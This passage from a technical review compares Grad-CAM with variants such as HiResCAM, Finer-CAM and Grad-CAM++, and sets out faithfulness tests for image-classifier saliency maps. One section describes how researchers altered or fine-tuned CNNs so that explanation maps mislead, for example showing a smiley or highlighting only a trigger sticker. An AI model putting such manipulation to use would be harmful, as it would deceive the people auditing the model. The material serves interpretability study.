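They then blurred each image everywhere except the regions that a map marked as positive, or everywhere except those it marked as negative. The table shows the average share of the top two species' combined probability that went to each species.

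| Part of the image left sharp | Top species, Grad-CAM | Top species, contrast | Second species, Grad-CAM | Second species, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive regions for that species | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions for that species | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The ordinary map fails most clearly in the last row. Keeping only the pixels that supposedly count against the second species should reduce its share, but the share rises from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring probably explains some of this, since removing information from an image tends to bring the shares of two competing classes closer together. But with the contrast maps, the share still moves in the right direction, even though the same number of pixels are blurred.

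In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues tested nine networks by changing pixels slightly in the direction of each kind of gradient. Following the ordinary gradient raised the class score, while following the contrast raised the probability and the accuracy.

The review also found that the original paper got one equation wrong, reported pixel changes a third of the size actually used, and described the heatmaps in too little detail to reproduce their appearance. It confirmed the numerical results, but they don't cover confident predictions because the bird test excluded images the network classified confidently.

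For the backdoored networks, the evidence on contrast is unclear. Yang and colleagues report in their text that contrastive outputs did worse than their preferred setting for methods like Grad-CAM, but in their summary of the same experiment they call the results competitive for these methods in particular.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how strongly to compare class $c$ with a similar class $d$. It differentiates $y^c - \gamma y^d$, so the channel weights become $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\alpha_k^d$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is Grad-CAM, and larger values shift the map from the whole object towards details. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the program averages over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU.

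The main example in the Finer-CAM paper is a blue grosbeak, which resembles the grandala, another blue bird. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores. Finer-CAM marks the wings, whose colour differs. It uses the classifier's learned weights for the grandala class and doesn't need a picture of a grandala.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They masked the 5% of pixels that a map marked most strongly and measured how much further the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. On three datasets, Finer-CAM increased this relative drop by about a tenth:

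| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion score, Grad-CAM | Deletion score, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The relative drop is Finer-CAM's own measure, and it favors what the method was designed to do. The two methods are almost equal on the older deletion score, which considers only the correct class and for which lower is better. Finer-CAM also had a higher localization score on the CUB-200 birds, 0.629 against 0.582, but its lead was much smaller on cars, 0.565 against 0.561.

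The toy example shows how these methods differ in their seeds and in their response to the shared term.

| What the backward pass explains | Seed for "cat" and "dog" | Cat map before the ReLU | Cat map with the shared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | (1, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| ReST | (1.0025, −0.0025) | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & -0.50 \\ -0.50 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 1.50 \\ 1.50 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$ |
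| Finer-CAM with $\gamma = 0.6$ | (1, −0.6) | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & -1.1 \\ -1.1 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Weighted contrast | (1, −1) | $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |

A shared term enters the map in proportion to the sum of the seed's entries. This sum is 1 for the raw score and ReST, 0.4 for Finer-CAM and 0 for the weighted contrast, so the weighted contrast is the only one of the four that the alteration cannot affect.

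Any comparison also depends on which classes it includes. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) uses a comparison between classes to outline objects in images. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the user supplies class names as text, and the model scores how well each one matches the image. Maps computed from the raw scores tend to overlap across classes. The paper suggests this happens because a caption can mention several objects, so CLIP's training never forces the classes to compete. Its version of Grad-CAM applies a softmax to the scores of the supplied names and computes each class's map from the resulting probability.

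It also adds background categories related to the classes. For a boat, a user might add "water". The softmax then subtracts part of the "water" map from the "boat" map, which should remove water that the boat map had marked. The same network and image would give a different map without the added category.

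## Whether the map shows what the network used

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and applies it at every position, although later layers may treat the positions differently. A position can therefore look important because of gradients at other positions. In the fully connected example, the bottom-right position is half as bright as the top-left one for this reason, even though the network has no weights in the bottom row.

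The error can be much larger. If the bottom-right activation of $A^1$ were 20 instead of 2, the cat score would still be 6 and the channel weights would still be 0.5 and −0.25. But the map before the ReLU would become

$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its brightest position would be one that has no effect on the score.

The objection applies to VGG-16, AlexNet and the earlier layers of any network, but not to the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, where each feature map has the same gradient at every position.

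### Multiplying position by position

Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as the feature map itself, with all its signs either kept or reversed. If the gradients strengthen one part of a feature map and reverse another, averaging loses this. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

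$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For "cat", the top-left position gets 2·4 = 8 and the top-right one gets −1·2 = −2. The bottom row has zero gradients, so the result is

$$H^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These values add up to 6, the cat score. Grad-CAM's four values before the ReLU add up to 2.

Draelos and Carin prove that this works for any network in which one fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. Such a network computes

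$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight from one position of feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ is the bias. The rest takes three steps:

1. The score is linear in the activations, so the gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is the weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$.
2. The HiResCAM value at a position is therefore the sum of weight times activation over all channels there.
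3. This is exactly the part of the score that comes from that position. Over all positions, the values add up to $y^c - b^c$.

If a map weights each activation separately, setting all activations at a position to zero would change the score by exactly the map's value there. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their mean, so its values are generally not parts of the score. Both methods reduce to CAM only with average pooling, where the weights are equal.

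The guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer and only networks with a single fully connected layer. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin say that neither method is guaranteed to mark only relevant positions. In the toy network with two activations, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, HiResCAM would assign 6 to $a$ and −3 to $b$, which add up to the score of 3. $a$ therefore appears to support the score strongly, but setting it to zero raises the score to 5.

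Part of the guarantee still holds in deeper networks. If the output doesn't depend on a position at all, the gradients at that position are zero, and so is its HiResCAM value.

### How far the two maps differ

The two methods would agree on standard ResNets and DenseNets, so Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. They trained these networks on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes, and compared each map with the true contribution of each position.

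HiResCAM's distance from the truth (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 0 for every class, which follows from the proof. For Grad-CAM, the average distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. These distances confirm that the two methods' maps differ in trained networks, but they don't measure how misleading a typical picture is.

In one photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. In chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network, mistakenly thinking it had used the wrong part of the body. These cases don't show how common such errors are, because Draelos and Carin selected them.

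They also asked 42 online workers to compare the two maps for 250 randomly chosen image-class pairs, without telling them which method had produced which map. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers called the Grad-CAM map more focused on the sofa, and 13% chose the HiResCAM map. Potted plants were among the exceptions, with 68% of the answers calling the HiResCAM map bigger and 22% the Grad-CAM map.

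Grad-CAM's maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better. At the best threshold for each method, class and network, the average overlap on the ResNet was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, it was 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin think averaging the gradients spreads the map beyond the positions the network used, by giving too much weight to a few feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. People would probably prefer Grad-CAM's maps on these networks, even though they are less faithful than HiResCAM's.

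Averaging each channel's gradients is still a reasonable way to find the features that matter for a class, and the weighted sum of the channels shows where those features occur. But a feature can occur in a place where it doesn't contribute to the class score.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this by cutting a network's connections to the lower part of the image, so any brightness a map shows there must be wrong.

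They began with a theorem about untrained networks. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer and a single linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and all other weights are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. For more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value at position $(i, j)$ over all such random networks satisfies

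$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^c_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the image beneath the filter. $\lVert m\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black. It is also the same in both halves of the image, so it does not depend on whether a position can affect the network's output.

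The theorem only describes an average over random networks. The random weights have mean zero, so the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. The average is positive because the final ReLU turns negative sums into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged. A particular random network may well leave a particular unseen position dark. The theorem also doesn't cover training, which could in principle produce feature maps that are active only where the network can use them.

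To test whether the map shows what the network used, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of 14×14 values. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows at zero. The top five rows still depend on much of the image below them, because each position has a large receptive field. As a result, only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no effect on the network's output.

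The network's top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the middle.

They tested the maps on two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal:

- For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal.
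- For STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal on top of another of its kind. They then cropped the pictures so that the lower animal lay mostly in the unseen zone.

Their score divides the map's strength in the unseen zone by the strength of the whole map and multiplies by 100. They measure strength as the square root of the sum of squared values, so the score isn't a percentage of the map's area or brightness. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, because $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$.

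Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on STACK-MIX and 21.6 on STACK-GEN, a little under half of what a uniform map would get. For an image with a score of 22.7, the unseen zone holds about 5% of the map's sum of squares. Scores varied a lot between images, with standard deviations of 13.4 and 11.6. In a typical map, most of the brightness was outside the unseen zone, but a viewer would often see the lower animal marked too.

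This is expected with convolution. A channel that learned to detect a bird in the upper part of the image also responds to a bird at the bottom, and Grad-CAM gives both responses the same weight.

HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets because the gradient is zero in the lower nine rows, even though this network has three fully connected layers and Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't cover it. But HiResCAM makes a different mistake, because its enlarged map is always black over the lower 61% of the image, while only the lowest 24% can't affect the network's output. An animal's legs in the area between could affect the answer through the receptive fields of higher positions, and HiResCAM would show their effect further up, so even an exact division of the score among positions in the last feature maps isn't an exact division among pixels.

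The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can mark an object that can't have affected the answer, even when the network classifies images well. It doesn't show how much of a normal Grad-CAM map is wrong, because the test network is artificial and an ordinary VGG-16 is unlikely to ignore a whole band of the image.

### Randomization tests

Grad-CAM has done better in tests that ask whether a map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two of them:

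- In the model parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They either randomized one layer at a time or worked down from the output until no trained weights remained.
- In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. It learned more than 95% of the wrong labels by heart but did no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

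If the maps stay the same, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. For comparison, an edge detector uses no network, yet its output can look like a convincing explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and pixel-gradient maps pass both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. When they randomized 17 blocks of layers in turn in Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, the Guided Grad-CAM pictures of a bird barely changed. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes both failing methods as essentially edge detectors.

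Grad-CAM's pass depends partly on the similarity measure. Under SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation. This may be only because smooth maps with large dark areas score as similar under SSIM, but it still makes the result less clear-cut.

A method has to pass these tests to be faithful, but passing isn't enough, because the tests can detect a method that ignores the network but not one that depends on it in the wrong way. Suppose a program computes pixel-gradient maps and flips each one left to right. The flipped maps change with the network's weights as much as the originals do, so the program passes even though it marks the wrong side of every image.

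Averaging causes an error that the tests can't detect. In the fully connected example, randomizing the top row of weights would change the channel weights and therefore the map. Grad-CAM would pass, even though it would still apply the new channel weights to a bottom row that the network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out for certain tasks.

A failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the images and the task. A photograph of a single object has little else for a map to mark, which may be one reason why maps from a trained and a random network can look alike. The paper used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to name the shape, one trained to name the digit, and a random one. On such tasks, guided backpropagation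 passed as well as the plain gradient did. This favours guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that Guided Grad-CAM would pass too.

### Networks altered to mislead

Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its Grad-CAM maps misleading. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed some of the weights and the architecture of a VGG-16. The altered network classified ImageNet images as before, with a top-1 accuracy of 71.59%, but Grad-CAM showed a smiley face for every image. Another version gave normal maps unless the image contained a particular sticker, in which case the map highlighted the sticker.

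These alterations exploit the difference between a score and its gradient. Part of a network can have large activations and gradients while its total effect on the score cancels out, and Grad-CAM uses only the activations and gradients. HiResCAM has the same weakness. Its values add up to $y^c - b^c$, so a feature map that adds a constant to the score still appears in the explanation even if the bias cancels that constant.

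Viering and colleagues describe this as a violation of implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with the same outputs for every input should have the same explanation. The principle is open to dispute, because two networks can reach the same outputs by different computations, and an explanation of how a network works should perhaps reflect that difference. But the smiley has no role in this network's answers, so a map that shows only the smiley is wrong whether or not one accepts the principle.

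An engineer who inspects the altered architecture could notice the additions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, avoided this by fine-tuning existing networks. They added a penalty based on the maps to the training objective, so training changed the maps while preserving accuracy. This worked on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and the changes carried over to the whole validation set.

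In the last two networks, Grad-CAM equals CAM at the last convolutional layer, so averaging can't be the cause of a misleading map. Fine-tuning may instead move information between positions. With large receptive fields, a position at the edge of the last feature maps can respond to an object in the centre of the image. The map would then divide the score correctly among positions, but a viewer who looked at the pixels beneath the bright area would draw the wrong conclusion about what the network used.

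Viering and colleagues say their results don't make Grad-CAM useless for normally trained networks, but they worry that nobody knows which properties of a network the method relies on, and that ordinary training might produce a network without them. Neither study shows ordinary training doing this, so in practice the risk is mainly with networks from untrusted sources.

### What the variants change

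Researchers have proposed many ways to improve Grad-CAM's weights, often to make the maps cover more of an object or to reduce noise. Most of these methods keep one weight per channel, and the fully connected example shows why they can't answer the objection. Only the first feature map is active at the top left and the bottom right, with activations of 4 and 2. With a weight of $\alpha_1$, those positions get values of $4\alpha_1$ and $2\alpha_1$, so any positive weight that highlights the top left also highlights the bottom right half as brightly.

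**Grad-CAM++.** Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, noticed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class. They illustrate this with three feature maps of 80 positions, which detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller detections fade from the map. Their method drops negative gradients and replaces the plain mean with a weighted sum:

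$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

where $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score, and $a^k_{ij}$ is set to zero wherever the gradient is zero. The positions affect how the weight comes about, but the finished weight again applies to the whole feature map.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, question whether the factors $a^k_{ij}$ do anything useful. The Grad-CAM++ derivation has one equation per class and many more unknown factors, so it can't determine them without further assumptions. It also treats the factors as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the activations. In VGG-16, nearly all the factors for a sample image lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the results were similar for 10,000 other images.

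If all the factors are about 1/2, scaling the map cancels them, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. The exceptions were extreme, with some factors exceeding half a million, because the denominator can come close to zero. Lerma and Lucas conclude that any advantage over Grad-CAM comes mainly from dropping negative gradients.

**XGrad-CAM.** This method averages the gradients in proportion to the activations. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula as

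$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}}\; g^k_{ij}$$

A gradient at a position where the feature map is inactive no longer counts. In the example, the weights are 4/6·2 = 1.33 and 2/4·(−1) = −0.5, and the map before the ReLU is

$$1.33A^1 - 0.5A^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.33 & -1 \\ -1 & 2.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

These values add up to 6, as HiResCAM's do. Each channel's total is now right, but XGrad-CAM spreads it over the channel's active positions. The first feature map adds 8 points to the cat score, and XGrad-CAM places 2.67 of them at the bottom right.

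**Ablation-CAM.** Instead of using a gradient, Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{y^c - y^c_{(k)}}{y^c}$$

where $y^c_{(k)}$ is the score without feature map $k$. Removing $A^1$ lowers the cat score from 6 to −2, so its weight is 8/6 = 1.33. Removing $A^2$ raises the score to 8, which gives a weight of −0.33. The method measures a real change, which helps when later layers are far from linear, but it removes the feature map everywhere at once. It also needs an extra run of the later layers for every channel, or 512 runs for VGG-16. *FD-CAM* (2022) switches groups of channels on and off and combines the results with gradients, which still leaves one weight per channel.

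*Score-CAM* (2019) also works without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the result. The feature map's weight depends on the difference between the network's score for this masked image and its score for a baseline image. In the version that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, a softmax turns these differences into positive weights that sum to one, so no feature map can count against the class.

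The mask keeps the parts of the image where the channel is active. The network's response to the masked image shows whether those parts together support the class, but not which of them do. If a channel responds to two birds but only one can affect the class score, both still appear in the map.

**LayerCAM.** LayerCAM weights each activation by the positive part of its own gradient, $\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$. According to Eshghi and colleagues, this makes it suitable for earlier layers, which have more spatial detail. In the example, the top left gets 8 and everything else gets 0, so the bottom row is dark. LayerCAM therefore meets the objection, but it leaves out evidence against the class. If one channel adds 8 to the score at some position and another subtracts 8 there, HiResCAM gives the position a value of 0 and LayerCAM gives it 8.

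The table compares the methods by their weights in the example and by their scores for the unseen zone, where lower is better.

| Method | Weights of $A^1$ and $A^2$ for "cat" | Bottom right relative to top left | Unseen zone, STACK-MIX | Unseen zone, STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 and −0.25 | half | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.14 and 0 | half | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.33 and −0.5 | half | 23.8 | 22.8 |
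| Ablation-CAM | 1.33 and −0.33 | half | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | positive, depending on the image | half | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| LayerCAM | different at each position | zero | not tested | not tested |
| HiResCAM | different at each position | zero | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores fit the argument, since all the tested methods with one weight per channel mark the unseen zone. The differences between most of these methods are small compared with the variation between images. Grad-CAM++ does worse than Grad-CAM, probably because it has no negative weights, so no channel can darken the map. Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern in the feature maps and no gradients, scored 51.7 and 55.8, higher than a uniform map would.

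Other variants deal with noise. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, and SSG-CAM, which smooths the gradients. Averaging can make a map more stable, but if the maps for all the copies highlight a position the network didn't use, the average will highlight it too.

**Fusion-CAM.** A recent approach is to combine several maps. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, start with a Grad-CAM map, which they consider precise but incomplete, and a Score-CAM map, which covers more of the object but with blurrier boundaries. Their program works in three stages:

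1. It sets the lowest values of the Grad-CAM map to zero, up to a chosen percentage.
2. It multiplies the image by each map, measures how much higher the class score is than for a black image, and uses these differences as weights to add the two maps.
3. It compares the combined map with the Score-CAM map at every pixel, after weighting both in the same way. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for their values at a pixel, the result is

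$$L = S\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}, \qquad S = 1-\lvert L_1-L_2\rvert$$

Where the maps agree, $S$ is close to 1 and the program keeps the larger value, but the result moves towards the average where they disagree.

The last stage works pixel by pixel but doesn't use position-specific gradients. Both original maps apply one weight per channel to the network's feature maps, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same place. If the network didn't use a position but the maps give it values of 0.5 and 0.4, then $S$ is 0.9 and the result is 0.495, close to the larger value. Dekdegue and colleagues treat agreement between the maps as a sign of reliable evidence, which would be more convincing if the maps came from independent methods.

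The weights in the second stage can't correct the error either. When part of an image has no effect on the network, brightening or darkening the map there doesn't change the score for the masked image. Removing weak values helps only if the false region is faint, and in the fully connected example that region is half as bright as the maximum.

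## How the maps score in tests and with people

Taimeskhanov and colleagues could prove that part of a map was wrong because they had prevented the network from using part of the image. With an ordinary network, researchers don't know in advance which regions it used, so they test maps indirectly. Some tests compare the map with the objects in the picture. Some change the image where the map is bright and record the effect on the output. Others give the map to people and see what they can do with it.

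### Comparing maps with objects

The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of a class's map lies on an object of that class. The score is the share of maps that hit. Because the test uses only the brightest point, a cat map that peaks on the cat's ear but also covers half the sofa still counts as a hit.

Selvaraju and colleagues changed the test to include classes that are not in the picture. They computed a map for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. A method could reject a class if the map's maximum was below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class back through the network as a series of probabilities.

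In a photograph with two classes, at least three of the five maps can score only by being rejected, so this version also tests the maps' strength. The network was a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. If it kept GoogLeNet's usual final layers, CAM would produce the same maps as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, apart from scale and the ReLU, and would probably have beaten c-MWP too.

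Other tests measure how well the whole map overlaps a box or outline. In medical imaging, an expert such as a radiologist draws the outline around the diseased tissue. A high overlap means the map would direct a doctor to the right place.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared maps from a network that answers questions about pictures with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. Across 1,374 question-picture pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give 0. The agreement is real but weak, and it's hard to say what a perfect map should score, because the network may not use the same parts of a picture as a person.

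### Why good localization is not faithfulness

A method can locate objects well without explaining any classifier. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared CAM and five later methods with a network trained on the few location-labelled images that the other methods used for tuning. None of the six matched this network. In the longer version of the study, the network located the object in 65.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.4% for CAM. On bird photographs, it scored 85.0 on a pixel-by-pixel measure, compared with 70.8 for CAM.

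That network learned to separate foreground from background. Its maps fit the objects better than CAM's, but they contain no information about why a classifier chose "duck".

A faithful map can also score badly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-ray images in which every picture of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If a network had learned to look for the cross, a map that marked it would be right about the network but would not overlap the tumour.

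A low overlap score alone doesn't show whether the map is wrong about the network or the network uses something other than the object.

### Covering patches and comparing the order

A test of faithfulness has to involve the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which show how much the class score changes when each patch of the image is covered. They ranked the patches by this change and then by their brightness in the heatmap. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows the average correlations for 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

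| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. The order of the methods supports this, but all the correlations are low. In the fully connected example, removing the activations at one position at a time lowers the cat score by 8 at the top left, raises it by 2 at the top right, and leaves it unchanged at the two bottom positions. The rank correlation with the Grad-CAM map is 0.83. If the bottom-right activation is 20 instead of 2, the brightest position on the map has no effect on the score, but the correlation is still 0.5. Four positions are too few for a fair comparison with a real image, but the example suggests that Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 leaves room for large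 errors.

Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map on a network built for CAM, so the difference between CAM's 0.208 and Grad-CAM's 0.254 probably comes from using different networks.

### Deletion, insertion and average drop

The deletion test removes pixels step by step, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map marks the pixels the network relies on, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. In this test, a large area is better.

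The toy network shows what deletion can detect. The table gives the probability of "cat" as the positions are deleted one by one, with ties broken in favour of the bottom left.

| Map that sets the order | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
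| Grad-CAM, bottom-right activation of 20 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM wrongly makes the bottom-right position half as bright as the top-left one, but its score is the same as HiResCAM's. Once the top-left position is removed, the probability is close to zero, and removing an irrelevant position next changes nothing. The error affects the score only when the irrelevant position is removed first, as in the last row. The test also uses only the order of the positions, not how bright each one is.

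The average drop in confidence depends on the map's brightness. Researchers multiply the image by the map, so the image turns black where the map is dark, and measure how far the class probability falls as a percentage of its original value. If the probability rises, the drop counts as zero. A lower average over many images is better. Some studies also report the share of images in which the probability rises.

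Maps with larger bright areas tend to get better average drop scores because they hide less of the image. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of zero, although it explains nothing.

### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes, because the network needs a complete image. If the test uses black squares, the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall because of the squares themselves. Yang and colleagues consider this departure from the training data a basic flaw of such tests.

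One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the pixels removed, so that it learns to handle the gaps. But the test then measures a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. In their backdoor test, Yang and colleagues replace the pixels that a map marks with pixels from the same photograph without the backdoor pattern. This avoids arbitrary fillings, but it works only on networks with a planted backdoor.

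Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much it matters what replaces the removed parts of an image. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and tested the maps on 116 scans. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them by a mechanism called attention instead of convolution. The researchers replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the network's computation.

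The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were made for transformers.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
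| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches are blacked out, Grad-CAM is barely better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, both are far better than random. Someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that the maps were all unrelated to the network.

Poolpol and colleagues say that the ranking of the methods depends on the filling, but of the four methods in the table, only the two best change places, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The choice of filling affected how far the scores were from random much more than it affected which method scored best.

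HiResCAM's poor result is consistent with its mathematical guarantee, which doesn't cover this transformer. The guarantee also concerns positions in the last layer rather than patches of the input.

### How much of the score comes from knowing the class

Some maps for transformers show only where the attention goes and are the same for every class. To compare them fairly with Grad-CAM, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient methods that don't depend on a class either. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes and used absolute gradients, so that evidence both for and against a class counted. This resembles using the seed (1, 1) in the fully connected example, which mixed the cat map with the dog map.

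| Method, with attention masking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| HiResCAM for one class | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| HiResCAM averaged over classes | 0.421 | 0.568 |

When the maps were made without class information, Grad-CAM lost most of its lead over random removal, while HiResCAM hardly changed. Poolpol and colleagues think part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having that information. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so mixing positive and negative gradients may have caused some of Grad-CAM's loss.

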